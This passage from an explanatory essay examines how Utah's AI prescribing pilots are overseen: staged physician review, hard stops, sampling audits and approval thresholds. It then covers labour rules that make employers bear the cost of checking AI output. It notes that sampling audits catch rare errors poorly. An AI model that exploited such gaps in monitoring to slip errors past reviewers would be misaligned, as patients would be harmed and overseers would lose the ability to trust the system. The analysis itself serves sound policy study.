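The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter checks than the press account does. In the first stage, two physicians independently approve each prescription. To advance, a company must show at least 95 percent agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are rules that require the system to refuse a patient or call in a physician, for example because the patient is pregnant. Later stages involve weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10 percent of cases.

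Checking a sample catches few rare errors. If 2,000 patients a month used the system and it made one error in 1,000 cases, a 10 percent sample would include an error about once every five months. Much of the protection therefore comes from the other rules. The system can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and a severe reaction must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours and puts every prescription back under physician review. Staged checking suits acne cream better than chemotherapy because a mistake with the cream usually does little harm and patients can see whether it is working.

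Nolla, the company, bears most of the burden of checking. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes it fully responsible for monitoring the system, requires it to carry insurance or insure itself, and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. Patients pay from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If a physician costs $150 an hour and takes two minutes to review a prescription, each review costs $5, about a month's fee. Nolla therefore has a strong financial reason to reach the sampling stage, and its chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. Outside auditors are meant to verify the company's claims.

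An earlier pilot in Utah uses an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the system recommended during the first five months, or 97 percent counting cases where only a second physician agreed. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension, saying it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live.

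The Utah Office of AI Policy set higher thresholds for Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 decisions in advance and must agree with more than 98 percent of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99 percent. Neither of Doctronic's figures would have met the first threshold. A threshold matters more than the number of cases, because without one a system can advance to the next stage simply by being used.

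An office could copy the method for documents it produces in large numbers, such as standard supplier briefings. It would have to decide beforehand what counts as an error, return to full checking after a serious one, and restart the count when it changed AI models. The method would be of little use for a strategy paper that a firm writes once.

### Paid time, training and the right to refuse

Labour rules and union contracts can also put the burden of checking on the employer. The examples below cover parts of the problem, but none guarantees a set amount of time for checking AI output. Many workplace agreements are private, so these examples don't show how common such guarantees are.

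In the United States, federal wage law requires employers to pay hourly staff for checking AI output, even at home, if the employer knows about the work and allows it. Many salaried professionals are exempt from overtime pay, so their employers can add checking to their workload without paying more. The EU AI Act's oversight duties won't cover most office drafting, because it isn't a high-risk use.

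Hollywood writers have a clearer right to refuse AI. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, a studio couldn't require a writer to use AI software and had to tell her if material it gave her was AI-generated. The agreement had no rule on how long a writer should get to check such material.

In 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken its contract with its journalists' union by introducing AI tools without the required notice or human oversight. The union could bring the case because the contract covered AI tools, so no journalist had to risk her job by refusing an assignment.

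In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, or a ruling from a conciliation board before introducing software that can monitor staff. A council can use this power to stop managers from judging people by AI usage logs, which would remove one reason for staff to accept drafts unchecked. But in 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block its employer's rules on ChatGPT, because staff used the tool through their own accounts and the employer couldn't see the data.
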